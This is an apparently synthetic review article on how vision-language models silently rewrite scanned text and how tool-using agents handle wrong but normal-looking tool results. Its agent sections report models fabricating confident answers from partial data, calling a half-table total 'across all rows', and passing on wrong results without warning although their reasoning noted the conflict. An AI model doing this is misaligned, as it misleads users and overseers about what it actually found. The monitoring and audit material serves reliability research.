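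Gemini-3-Flash, a general model from Google, restored none of the scrambled words and was about as faithful as the traditional recognisers in English, so a vision-language model can transcribe without rewriting. Ordinary accuracy scores wouldn't have distinguished it from Qwen3.5-4B, because both misread 0.35% of words on unaltered pages. A bigger model isn't necessarily more faithful. In a separate comparison within the Qwen3.5 family, scrambling added 1.48 points to the error rate of the 4-billion-parameter version and 1.44 points to that of the 27-billion-parameter version.

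The differences between the classes are less clear outside English. In Chinese, the alterations raised Gemma4-E2B's error rate by about eight points but didn't raise that of Qwen3-VL-4B, another small general model. Tesseract misread 40% of Korean words even on unaltered pages, so its lack of a strong language prior is little help there. Most of the general models in the study were small, and all were weaker than the best models of December 2026, so the ranking of individual systems will become outdated sooner than the method.

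### Extra errors on untouched words

The altered words also led to mistakes elsewhere on the page. When Lee and colleagues scrambled some of the words, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words rose 7.3-fold, from 0.4% to 2.9%, and olmOCR's rose about ninefold, from 0.4% to 3.8%. Gemini-3-Flash's rate rose only from 0.35% to 0.41%. The traditional recognisers' rates rose at most 2.7-fold across all three kinds of alteration.

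Most of the errors occur on unaltered words because these make up most of the page. A typical English page in the test had about 600 words, and scrambling altered 44 of them. At the rates above, Qwen3-VL-4B would make about 2 errors on the altered words and 16 on the others, compared with 2 or 3 on the whole page before any alteration.

Lee and colleagues suspect that these errors and the rewriting share a cause, because models that did more of one tended to do more of the other. Another possible explanation is that models sometimes skip lines, since every word in a skipped line counts as an error, whether altered or not. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rates on altered and untouched words were fairly close (4.0% and 2.9%), as we would expect if it sometimes got whole stretches of text wrong. Either way, checking only the misspelled words on a page would miss most of the errors.

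### Where rewriting happens inside one model

To find out how rewriting arises, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a 36-layer model, to name it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of cases when the letters were scrambled and 6.0% when the word was visually altered. It never did so when the letters were random, presumably because "xkpmewqi" gives no clue that the original word was "standard".

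The researchers compared the model's internal representation of the page with the original word and with the altered word, at every fourth layer and at the last. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity stayed above 0.999 up to layer 12. By the last layer, it dropped to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for visually altered words and 0.32 for random letters.

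They then sorted the scrambled words into four equal groups by their similarity in the last layer. The model restored 20 words, and 19 of them were in the group with the highest similarity, about 19% of that group. (The paper gives 4.66% for this group, but that is the percentage of the words in all four groups.) The model restored none of the words in the two groups with the lowest similarity.

The model put up to 2.1 times as much attention weight on a scrambled word as on the original in an early layer, and 1.9 times as much in a late one. The extra weight shows that the alteration affected the processing, so inattention doesn't seem to be why the model sometimes wrote the familiar word anyway.

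The model restored short words most often. It restored 18 of the 208 scrambled words with four to six letters, 2 of the 63 with seven, and none of the 138 that were longer. A long word has more letters to shuffle, so the result looks less like the original. The exact cut-off may not apply to other models, because this test produced only 20 restored words from one small model. But many surnames and place names have four to six letters, so they deserve extra checking.

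The similarity score can't be used to flag errors in a working pipeline, because calculating it requires the original word. In the probe, the model also sometimes gave a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, such as "robocalls" for "coverage" in an article about robocalls. The researchers attribute this to the alterations. But the model gave an unrelated word for 2.8% of unaltered words and about 4% of altered ones, so in most cases it may have failed to find the highlighted spot.

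### Telling the model not to correct

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to correct the text. Lee and colleagues used a longer prompt to warn two models about typos and random letters and instruct them, "do not correct or fix any words". With this prompt, the rise in errors from unaltered to altered pages was roughly 30 to 50% smaller.

But the instruction also made the models slightly worse on unaltered pages, which makes the rise look smaller. Overall word error rates improved more modestly.

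| Page | Qwen3-VL-4B, plain prompt | With the instruction | Qwen3.5-4B, plain prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.29% | 0.66% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| Scrambled words | 2.33% | 1.73% | 1.73% | 1.38% |
| Visually altered words | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.88% | 1.44% |
| Random letters | 1.98% | 1.79% | 0.99% | 0.84% |

The instruction reduced total errors on altered pages by 10 to 26%. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it lowers error by 0.60 points on a scrambled page but raises it by 0.37 on an unaltered one. It therefore reduces errors overall only if at least about four in ten pages are as full of misspellings as the test pages, which is true of few collections. An archive might still want the instruction if it considers a restored word worse than an ordinary misreading. Letting the models reason before answering brought almost no further improvement, and neither model wrote any real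 reasoning.

A pipeline could instead ask the model to list the misspellings it sees, but current evidence gives little reason to trust the list. In *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, Liang and Zhang (2025) gave models everyday images containing real spelling mistakes. GPT-4o found 33% of the misspelled words or characters, and Claude Sonnet 4 found 28%. Both are older models, but a model that misses most misspellings when asked to find them can't be relied on to report the ones it corrects while transcribing.

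### Product codes in real documents

Lee and colleagues also tested 150 real documents that contained Amazon product codes, such as B0CNSR37BD. Each code has ten characters and no meaning, so a language prior doesn't help a model read it. In one setup, a vision-language model extracted the codes directly from the page. In the other, a document reader transcribed the page and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger language model, picked the codes out of the text. The researchers scored both setups with F1, which is high only if a system finds most of the codes and returns few wrong ones.

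The median score was 93.5% for the two-stage pipelines and 68.6% for direct reading. The best pipeline, which used MinerU2.5-Pro to read the page, reached 99.1%. Six of the seven pipelines beat four of the five direct readers. The exceptions were a pipeline built on PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, which scored 74.5%, and the direct reader Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 93.8%.

The comparison favours the pipelines because the direct readers were all small models (two to four billion parameters) that had to both read the page and identify the codes. A stronger direct reader might well close the gap. The two best pipelines also used vision-language models to read the page, so the result supports separating reading from extraction, but not avoiding vision-language models. Separation also makes auditing easier because the intermediate text shows whether a wrong code came from the reader or the extractor.

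### Unfamiliar text and old scripts

A document reader can make more errors on strange text even if it isn't rewriting. When Liang and colleagues printed pages of random letters, DeepSeek-OCR's precision score in its most compressed mode fell from 88% to 20%. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, lost only 5 points and still scored about 90%. But DeepSeek-OCR's mistakes were mostly nonsense, such as "E'vuol" for "EYuoV", because it had trouble copying unusual sequences of letters, not because it turned them into real words.

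The same study suggests that using more image data per page reduces the influence of the language prior. DeepSeek-OCR lets users vary this amount. Liang and colleagues replaced ordinary words with odd ones, such as "Squeaker" for "Speaker", which lowered the model's score by 11 points in the most compressed of three modes but only 0.6 in the most detailed. When a reader offers several resolutions, the lowest is a poor choice for exact transcription.

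For old books, the training material can matter more than the design. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional recognisers on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Kraken, a traditional recogniser trained on similar books, had a median character error rate of 3.1% in Arabic, while the best vision-language model had 10.5%. In Greek, the two tied on character errors at 4.1%, but Kraken got fewer words wrong. Tesseract, the other traditional recogniser, was trained mainly on synthetic or modern print and had the highest error rate in Arabic, at 24.6%.

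The vision-language models also made some errors that neither recogniser made, such as repeating text endlessly or putting Latin letters into Arabic lines. When the researchers altered the printed characters, every vision-language model lost more accuracy than either recogniser. The researchers say this is consistent with repair, but acknowledge that unfamiliar letter sequences could also explain it.

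### Accurate pages with invented names

The Uruguayan study, *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested models on 175 page images from microfilms of documents produced mainly by government agencies during the 1973–1985 dictatorship. Investigators and historians use the archive to identify victims and reconstruct what happened to them, so plausible but invented text does real harm. For privacy reasons, the researchers tested only models they could run on their own machines.

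The models were prompted to preserve spelling, invent nothing and write "[ilegible]" for text they couldn't read. Systems with their own fixed prompt used that instead. The table gives character error rates for six of the 18 systems.

| System | Kind | Median page | Average over pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 4 | General | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| Surya-OCR | Specialised | 4.0% | 8.9% |
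| docTR | Traditional | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| PP-OCRv5 | Traditional | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.9% | 20.9% |

On a typical page, Qwen 3.6 was far more accurate than any traditional recogniser, but it failed badly on a few pages, which made its average error rate much worse than its median. docTR had a slightly lower average character error rate than Qwen 3.6, although it got about twice as many words wrong (31% against 15%). Some models left out large parts of a page or got stuck in a loop, often after a long row of dots.

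The more worrying errors hardly affect these numbers. Some models added people to lists of names, even where the print was clear. Others replaced one person or country with another, usually where the original was easy to read. Suppose a model writes "Paraguay" for "Uruguay" on a page of 2,000 characters. The sentence is now about a different country, but the change takes only three edits, so the character error rate rises by 0.15 percentage points.

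Where the page was too damaged to read, most of the models compared wrote plausible words despite being instructed to mark such text. Different models wrote different words for the same patch, which suggests that the words came from the models' priors. The models also corrected spelling inconsistently. For example, Qwen 3.6 corrected the typist's "avejas" but kept "permamentes". Surya corrected less than the others, but it often read unclear Spanish words as English ones.

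The researchers present these failures as examples and don't count them, so we can't tell from this study how often a model would add a name. Even a rare invented name matters in an archive of this kind, because a reader may think it belongs to a real person. DocTR didn't correct spelling in their examples, but it sometimes misread letters, so it didn't always preserve the original either.

### Training a model to leave gaps

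Training might stop a model from filling gaps when instructions don't. He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to handle blurred and covered text. They first gave it worked examples that reasoned about which characters were visible. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training favours the ones that score higher. An answer scored well if it kept the clear characters, included those a person could still make out, and left a space for the rest. If something covered the "ti" in "Beautiful", the right answer was "Beau", a gap and "ful".

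The researchers tested models on 400 degraded cards, receipts and other documents, and scored how closely their answers matched the correct ones, character by character. The trained model averaged 58%, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% for GPT-4o. Most of the gain came from the worked examples, which alone brought the model to 52%. On ordinary reading tests, the trained model did about as well as the original.

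GPT-4o's score of 23% on the *clear* characters is too low to be explained by misreading alone, so the test probably also measured whether a model sorted characters into clear and unclear by the study's criteria, which its own model had been trained to apply. A score of 58% is also far from reliable. Still, the study shows that a small model can learn to leave gaps without losing its general reading ability, so buyers can reasonably ask vendors whether they have trained their models to do this.

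### Correcting historical text after recognition

Libraries hold millions of pages that older software transcribed badly. Transcribing them all again is expensive, so correcting the existing text with a language model is an appealing alternative. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 18th-century English books and on Finnish newspapers from 1836 to 1918, using models from 2024 that received only the text.

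In English, GPT-4o removed 58% of the character errors, and Llama-3.1-70B, the best model a library could run itself, removed 39%. Llama improved most passages, whether they started with few errors or many. In Finnish, GPT-4o removed only 12%, and every other model made the text worse. Llama-3.1-70B increased the errors by 47%. None of the downloadable models officially supported Finnish, and models guess less accurately in languages they handle poorly.

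About 22% of the words in the English collection were wrong before correction, so, as with rough speech transcripts, there was plenty to fix.

The result also depends on what counts as an error. English printers of the period often used a long s that looks like an f, and older Finnish often has w where modern Finnish has v. The models modernised these letters, and Kanerva and colleagues did not count this as an error. Under a strict comparison, GPT-4o's improvement in English would have dropped to 35%, and the model would have made the Finnish text 10% worse instead of 12% better. Modern letters help someone searching for a word, but they remove evidence that a historian of spelling needs.

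The Llama models often added remarks to their output, such as a list of their corrections. Llama-3.1-70B would have increased the English errors by 54% without a program that compared the output with the input and cut such additions from the start and end. Passages of 50 to 100 words gave notably worse results than passages of 200 or 300, and showing the larger models the preceding passage helped them with the first words of the next.

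Other studies are less encouraging. Gómez Rey and colleagues tested 13 pipelines on 15 Spanish documents about the Visigoths. Marker, a reader built on specialised vision models, got 98.7% of characters right by itself, but only 82.8% after Qwen3-8B, a small language model, corrected its output. Correction lowered the overall accuracy of every reader in the study, despite an instruction to keep the content exactly as it was. In one case the model changed the correct Latin "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores".

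On clean scans, Marker's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 51.7%. Over-correction of single words can't explain the whole drop. The researchers report that the model sometimes returned explanations instead of corrected text. A filter like the one Kanerva and colleagues used might have prevented part of the loss.

Karamolegkou and colleagues found that text-only correction significantly improved the output of four out of seven systems in Greek and worsened that of six out of seven in Arabic. Levchenko's *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) found that correction made transcripts of 18th-century Russian print worse. The Gemini and Qwen models in that study beat traditional recognition when they read the pages directly, but they inserted old letters from the wrong historical period. A language prior can therefore make a text look older than it is, as well as modernise it.

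Giving the correcting model the page image doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition*, Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza (2025) had models from 2024 check their own transcripts of handwriting against the image. On modern English handwriting, GPT-4o's character error rate fell from 1.75% to 1.39%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 1.75% to 8.55%. They found no consistent gain across the collections.

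### Search, data extraction and exact transcription

Repairs mostly help search. People type correctly spelled words, so a page that says "already" is easier to find than one that says "ayreadl". The *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) also favoured correct word forms over exact reproduction of the page. A vision-language model is a good default for search, and correcting old transcripts can be worthwhile in English. If the model handles a language less well, a library should first test it on a few hundred pages that people have transcribed by hand. If the library indexes the original text alongside the repaired text, readers can still find a name that the model changed.

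For data extraction, such as pulling codes and totals from invoices, the evidence favours a specialised document reader followed by a separate model that picks out the fields. The reader should have a low error rate on random letters, because codes and reference numbers are more like random letters than prose. If the scans are often blurred or torn, the reader should also be able to leave a gap where text is unreadable. A buyer can test this by covering part of a field and checking the output.

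For legal and archival transcription, Lee and colleagues recommend a traditional recogniser or a carefully chosen specialised reader. This works well for clean modern print in English, where Tesseract and docTR misread fewer than 1% of words. It doesn't work for pages like the Uruguayan microfilms, where docTR misread a quarter of the words on the median page and Qwen 3.6 misread 5%. A large collection in a uniform style may justify training a recogniser such as Kraken on samples from it.

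Where that isn't practical, an archive can use a vision-language model for the draft and run a traditional recogniser on the same pages for comparison. On badly damaged pages, the two transcripts will differ in too many places for anyone to check them all. A person should at least compare the names, dates and numbers with the image, look for names that only the vision-language model produced, and mark the passages that nobody can read.

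## Handling tool results that are wrong but look normal

An agent is a language model that can use software tools, such as a database, a web search or a calculator. To call a tool, the model writes a request with the tool's name and inputs. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, runs the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model reads the result, then makes another call or answers the user. The tool is therefore the stage upstream of the model.

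Suppose a model asks a bank's system for an account balance. If the system is down, the reply may have the status "error" and mention a timeout. The model can respond sensibly to that without knowing anything about the account. But if the system returns last week's balance with the status "ok", the reply looks normal. To catch the mistake, the model needs something to compare the balance with, such as a payment from earlier in the task. A result like this, which is well formed and reports success but is wrong or incomplete, is a quiet failure.

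*RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, covers several kinds of wrong results that look normal: a value from a nearly identical item, a changed attribute, a number in the wrong range and out-of-date information. Some results state the failure in their text. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes web services that return "200 OK", the standard code for success, with the text "Service under maintenance".

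The main danger with tool results is that a model will accept wrong input and present it as a finished answer, whereas with transcripts and scans it was that the model would change correct input.

### The broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) tested five language models with a calculator that returned wrong answers to simple problems such as 9 × (20 + 7). The wrong answers had a changed digit, added or missing digits, or a flipped sign. Accuracy dropped by up to 47% compared with the models' best results without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it.

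When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool could be wrong raised the model's accuracy from 46% to 81%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 86% to 89%.

The models did better when they only had to accept or reject a result. In a test where half the results were correct, GPT-4 made the right choice 92% of the time without any warning. Models often rejected a wrong result even on problems they had failed to answer correctly themselves. They caught errors more often when more characters had changed, but the size of the numerical error mattered much less.

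These models are now old, and each judged only a single result, whereas an agent partway through a longer task has a plan to follow and many results to read.

### Explicit errors and corrupted values in the same tasks

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, October 2026) tested agents on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems for travel booking, share trading, file management and similar work. The six models were three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and a related model that doesn't.

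The harness injected one of four faults or none. A tool could time out, disappear, reject an input as if someone had renamed it, or return a corrupted value. Corruption included changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Kraishan removed the trials in which the agent never triggered the fault, leaving 1,694 of 1,920.

Another language model then read the tool's result and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told whether there had been a fault. Its judgments matched a human's in 86% of a sample of cases.

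| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | System ended in the same state as in a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed input | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The three explicit errors together come to 91.3%. They call for different responses (retry, find another tool, rewrite the request), yet agents noticed them about equally often. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error message than to the content of the result.

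In the first row, agents reported a problem 26.8% of the time when no fault had been injected and the call had succeeded. Kraishan points out that the simulated systems produce real errors, such as failed logins, so some agents may have been reacting to an earlier error. Others may have raised false alarms, or the judging model may have misclassified their responses.

Some of the 58.8% would have reported a problem even without the corruption. If the agents that missed the corruption still reported problems at the baseline rate of 26.8%, only about 44% caught it, since 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.268 ≈ 0.59. The same adjustment gives 88% for explicit errors, twice the rate for corrupted values.

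The last column can miss harm from corrupted values, because the corruption changed only what the agent read, not the underlying system. An agent could leave every booking in order and still tell the user the wrong price. Corrupted values also look almost harmless in that column because even two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found a similar problem with faults modelled on real incidents. Wrong values spread in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of the runs with spreading errors still passed as successful.

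### A revenue total from half the rows

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford graded the agents' final answers on 30 tasks. The tasks used real files, small databases and a local web server, and each offered another way to get the answer if a tool failed. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all weaker than the best models of December 2026.

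Across 2,100 runs with a fault, 45.6% of the answers were correct and 37.1% were honest failures, in which the agent said the data were unavailable or gave no result. The other 17.3% were confident wrong answers, which the researchers call fabrications. The fabrication rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When the system refused permission, agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs and fabricated in 15.3%. When the tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated in 38.3%. That figure is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the result had only one row to begin with.

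In one case, an agent had to add up revenue, and the correct total was $48,750. The tool returned half of the rows, which came to $32,000. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00".

The arithmetic was correct and every number came from the tool, but the agent had received only half the table and wrongly described its total as "across all rows". The missing rows held $16,750, about a third of the revenue, so doubling the total to account for them would have given $64,000, which is too high. A count of the rows in the full table would have revealed the gap, but nothing in the answer suggested that the user should ask for one.

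When data came back cut short or garbled, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. These faults were persistent, so repeating the call wouldn't have fixed the data. The agents had to notice the problem and use the other route.

### Changing only the returned content

The faults in the main test differed in several ways, including which tools they affected and whether a retry could work. To isolate the effect of what the tool returned, Kaynar and colleagues varied only that and kept the tool, the timing and the persistence of the fault the same.

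| Returned content | Correct | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

When agents received an explicit refusal instead of partial data, they gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, while the share of honest failures hardly changed. The refusal presumably prompted them to look for another source. The effect varied by model, with fabrication falling from 25% of runs to none for DeepSeek-V4 but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B.

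Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper split. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never returned a usable one. They counted an answer as dishonest if it invented a value, passed on unusable content as the answer, or gave a false reason for refusing.

With the standard prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool's status was "error", but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the status was "ok" and "[REDACTED]" replaced the value.

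Truncated replies led to dishonest answers only 3.5% of the time in this study, far below the 38.3% that Kaynar and colleagues found for partial data. This is probably because the truncated replies broke off before the requested value, so the value was visibly missing. In the revenue example, the remaining rows still looked like a complete table.

### Checking answers in code

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, which combines a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. Once an error has appeared, the model reviews each of the agent's steps and can send it advice. The monitor then checks the final answer:

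1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and objects if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the result differs.
4. In the remaining cases, the model checks that the answer addresses the question.

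The agent can revise its answer once after an objection, so a mistaken objection doesn't necessarily turn a correct answer into a wrong one. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. Some of the gain probably came from a stronger model advising weaker ones. That advice also accounted for most of the overhead, adding about six model calls per run.

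The code was important because the language model was bad at distinguishing true answers from false ones. An early version of the monitor relied only on the model to detect fabricated answers, and it flagged 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

The monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the fourth check, they didn't fall at all. In the revenue example, the code would approve the answer because it would add up only the rows the agent had received and get the same $32,000. The advice doesn't help either, because it starts only after an error, and a shortened table doesn't produce one. In 224 of 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted.

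Checks written in code are also less reliable for text. The automatic checks in *Outcome Monitors* caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 that corrupted text while leaving it plausible. A program can easily reject a negative stock count, but no simple rule detects a product description that belongs to a different product.

### Why the findings on reasoning differ

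Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed fewer faults, whereas Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated more when they couldn't reason in writing. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the difference. The researchers altered web search results, calculations and another model's summaries, then checked whether the wrong content appeared in the final answer.

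| Study | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Reasoning models and their siblings | Agent treats the result as a problem | 9.3 points lower for reasoning models |
| Kaynar and colleagues | The same models with and without written reasoning | Confident wrong final answer | 8.3 points higher without reasoning |
| Yang and colleagues | Two sizes of Qwen3, each in a thinking and a non-thinking version | Wrong content in the final answer | 3 to 19 points lower for thinking versions |

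Kraishan compared models with different training, so the gap may not come from reasoning itself. The result also combines explicit errors with corrupted values, and it was clearest for the Qwen pair. The way the study measured noticing may explain more of the gap. It counted an agent as noticing a fault only if the agent wrote about it, so a model that spotted the fault in its private reasoning but didn't mention it would count as having missed it.

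Yang and colleagues found that models often pass on a wrong tool result without warning the user, even when their reasoning mentions a conflict. In runs where two Qwen thinking models passed on a wrong calculation, the reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 to 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64 to 73% of the time. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that passed on wrong search results or calculations included a warning.

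Kaynar and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect of reasoning, because they tested each model with and without written reasoning. Without it, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while correct answers stayed at about 46%. So turning off reasoning to save time or money carries a risk. But reasoning isn't sufficient protection, since when data was partial, agents still fabricated in 38% of runs with reasoning, compared with 52% without reasoning.

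Kraishan's result is a reason not to expect a reasoning model to tell users about more problems. The reasoning models in that study changed their next action 10.4 points more often after a fault, but they didn't recover more often.

### Prompts that ask for checking or honesty

Telling an agent to be careful has worked in some studies and failed in others. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains for recent agents on corrupted data, measured on ToolMaze, its set of 400 tasks for testing how agents recover from faults. The paper's longer prompt warned that tools could fail, told agents to check that values were reasonable, and explained when to stop.

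| Instruction | Study | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly check each result | Kraishan | Corrupted values noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Report missing data and never invent a value | Kaynar and colleagues | Fabrications, permission refused | 15% | 6% |
| The same | Kaynar and colleagues | Fabrications, partial data | 38% | 40% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | Yang and colleagues | Wrong calculations passed on | 40.2% | 30.4% |
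| Watch for failures, with advice on what to do | Zhu and colleagues | Tasks completed after one corrupted result, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| State whether retrieval worked before answering | Sethi and colleagues | Dishonest answers | 14.1% | 0.9% |

These measures differ too much to rank the prompts, but the honesty instruction helped when the agent had received an error and might otherwise have made up an answer. It didn't help with partial data, because the agent didn't know anything was missing and so had no reason to think its answer was dishonest.

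The ToolMaze prompt was tested on errors that were easier to detect and correct. Zhu and colleagues deliberately made the corrupted results obvious, with values such as a negative price or a city at −50°C. An agent that looked for mistakes could find them and get correct data by repeating the call. The standard prompt also told agents never to replace a tool result with their own knowledge, which may have discouraged them from questioning the results.

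Kraishan's instruction had no clear effect on either of the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 that received it. A similar warning worked well for Sun and colleagues, but their models had only one tool result to judge. Kraishan suggests that a general reminder is less effective when an agent is working on a longer task. The test covered one instruction and one model family, so it isn't strong evidence against prompts in general.

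The last instruction in the table makes the model write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before it answers. Ordinary code can read that line and stop a failed result from reaching the next stage. But the tool in this test never returned a usable value, and most of the failures were visible in its reply. A model that mistakes a partial table for a complete one would probably write "OK".

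Telling agents to be more suspicious can also make them worse at using correct results. When Yang and colleagues told agents to compare search results with what they already knew, the agents passed on fewer wrong answers (67.6%, down from 75.4%), but their accuracy with correct search results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling agents to verify conflicts instead reduced wrong answers only to 70.0% but didn't lower accuracy.

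### Do stronger models trust tools more?

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models a tool that predicted the subject area of scientific papers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model agreed with the tool 60% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter model agreed 98% of the time. In 83% of cases, the larger model called the tool once and did not check a second signal that flagged likely errors.

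The smaller model, however, was less accurate than the tool, so its disagreements did more harm than good. Deferring to the tool made the larger model less accurate than it could have been. On papers with many neighbours in the same field, the tool was right 71% of the time, while a simple lookup of the neighbours' subjects would have been right 81% of the time. Both models are small and the task is narrow.

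*The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) reports the opposite trend, also mostly with small models. It tested whether a model would rely on an outdated conclusion from an earlier stage when it also had a current note. In all four kinds of task, more capable models relied on the outdated conclusion less. The current note may explain the difference, since it gave these models the evidence against the old conclusion, while Wang and Vemuri's models had to look for it.

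Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally passed on less wrong content, but the trend was weak and did not hold for every tool. For example, GPT-OSS-120B passed on slightly more wrong calculations than the 20-billion-parameter version.

They also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on web searches that returned plausible wrong answers. All four repeated the wrong answer roughly half the time. The models did so in 33 to 40% of cases even on questions they had answered correctly without a search. In the main test, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

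ToolMaze suggests that models improve faster at ordinary tasks than at recovering from faults. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in task completion when there were no faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when there were no faults and about 6% after a single corrupted result. With the longer prompt, it completed 28% after a corrupted result. Even with this prompt, the models' recovery rate was on average 37 points lower for corrupted results than for explicit errors.

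A small pilot, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), shows that a model can be good at a task and still be misled by a bad tool. A corrupted image-analysis tool made all four models less accurate than they were without it. The model that read images best on its own dropped 75 points from 90% accuracy, while the one that read them worst dropped 6 points from 72%.

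Distrusting every tool result would also cause errors. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models for several mistakes, including skipping a necessary tool and ignoring a correct result. The best model used tools properly in 86% of cases. In mathematics, *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined wrong answers where the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's output. In more than half of these cases, the model used its own reasoning over the tool's output.

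A stronger model is a reasonable choice, but checks are still needed. Yang and colleagues found that models passed on wrong search results more often for facts that change quickly, which they are less likely to have learned. Errors in a company's revenue or a customer's balance are even harder to catch, because the model has never learned the correct figure. Even a stronger model can then detect only inconsistencies or odd gaps in the data.

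### Turning quiet failures into errors

Agents handle explicit errors much better than quiet ones, so the harness should turn quiet errors into explicit ones where it can. Wright and colleagues offer a component that reads each tool result and judges whether the call did what the user needed. In a test on database queries, it nearly doubled one measure of how many queries the agent at least partly completed. This approach suits replies like "Service under maintenance", where the text reveals the problem.

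To detect truncated data, the harness needs information from outside the result. A database can count the matching rows separately, and many web services indicate whether there are more pages. If the harness expects 40 rows and receives 20, it can fetch the rest or return an error. The experiment that varied only the returned content suggests that returning an error is safer than passing on the partial data, at least when the agent has another source.

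A reliability label is a weaker signal. Yang and colleagues labeled altered search results as low-reliability and told six models to take the labels into account. The models still passed on the wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 75% without labels.

Row counts and status checks won't catch a complete, well-formed reply that contains the wrong number. For figures that matter, such as a payment or a dose, the harness can compare the value with a second source that doesn't draw on the same data. If there is no such source, a person has to check the figure against the original record.

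## Measuring silent repairs and the errors that follow

The owner of a pipeline can measure its silent repairs on a few hundred of its own recordings, pages or tool results.

### An audit in five steps

1. Save what every stage receives and produces: the recording or page, the recogniser's text with its confidence scores, the corrected text and the final answer.
2. Have people write a correct reference for a sample, and line up the recogniser's text and the corrected text with it.
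3. Label each change the model made as helpful, harmful or neutral.
4. Record whether the pipeline marked the change or flagged the word as doubtful.
5. Run the final task on the correct text, the raw text and the repaired text.

Saving the outputs matters because a second run may not reproduce them. Gómez Rey and colleagues note that a language model's corrections vary from run to run. Providers also change hosted models. In *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, Nguyen and Zang (2026) used a hosted model to rate reading errors, and its provider replaced it with another version during the study. The log should therefore include the model version, prompt and settings.

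The reference text has to be correct. For *MultiOCR-QA*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) generated questions and answers from historical texts that came with supposedly correct transcripts. The German transcripts still had so many errors that native speakers rated the correctness of the answers at 1.6 out of 5.

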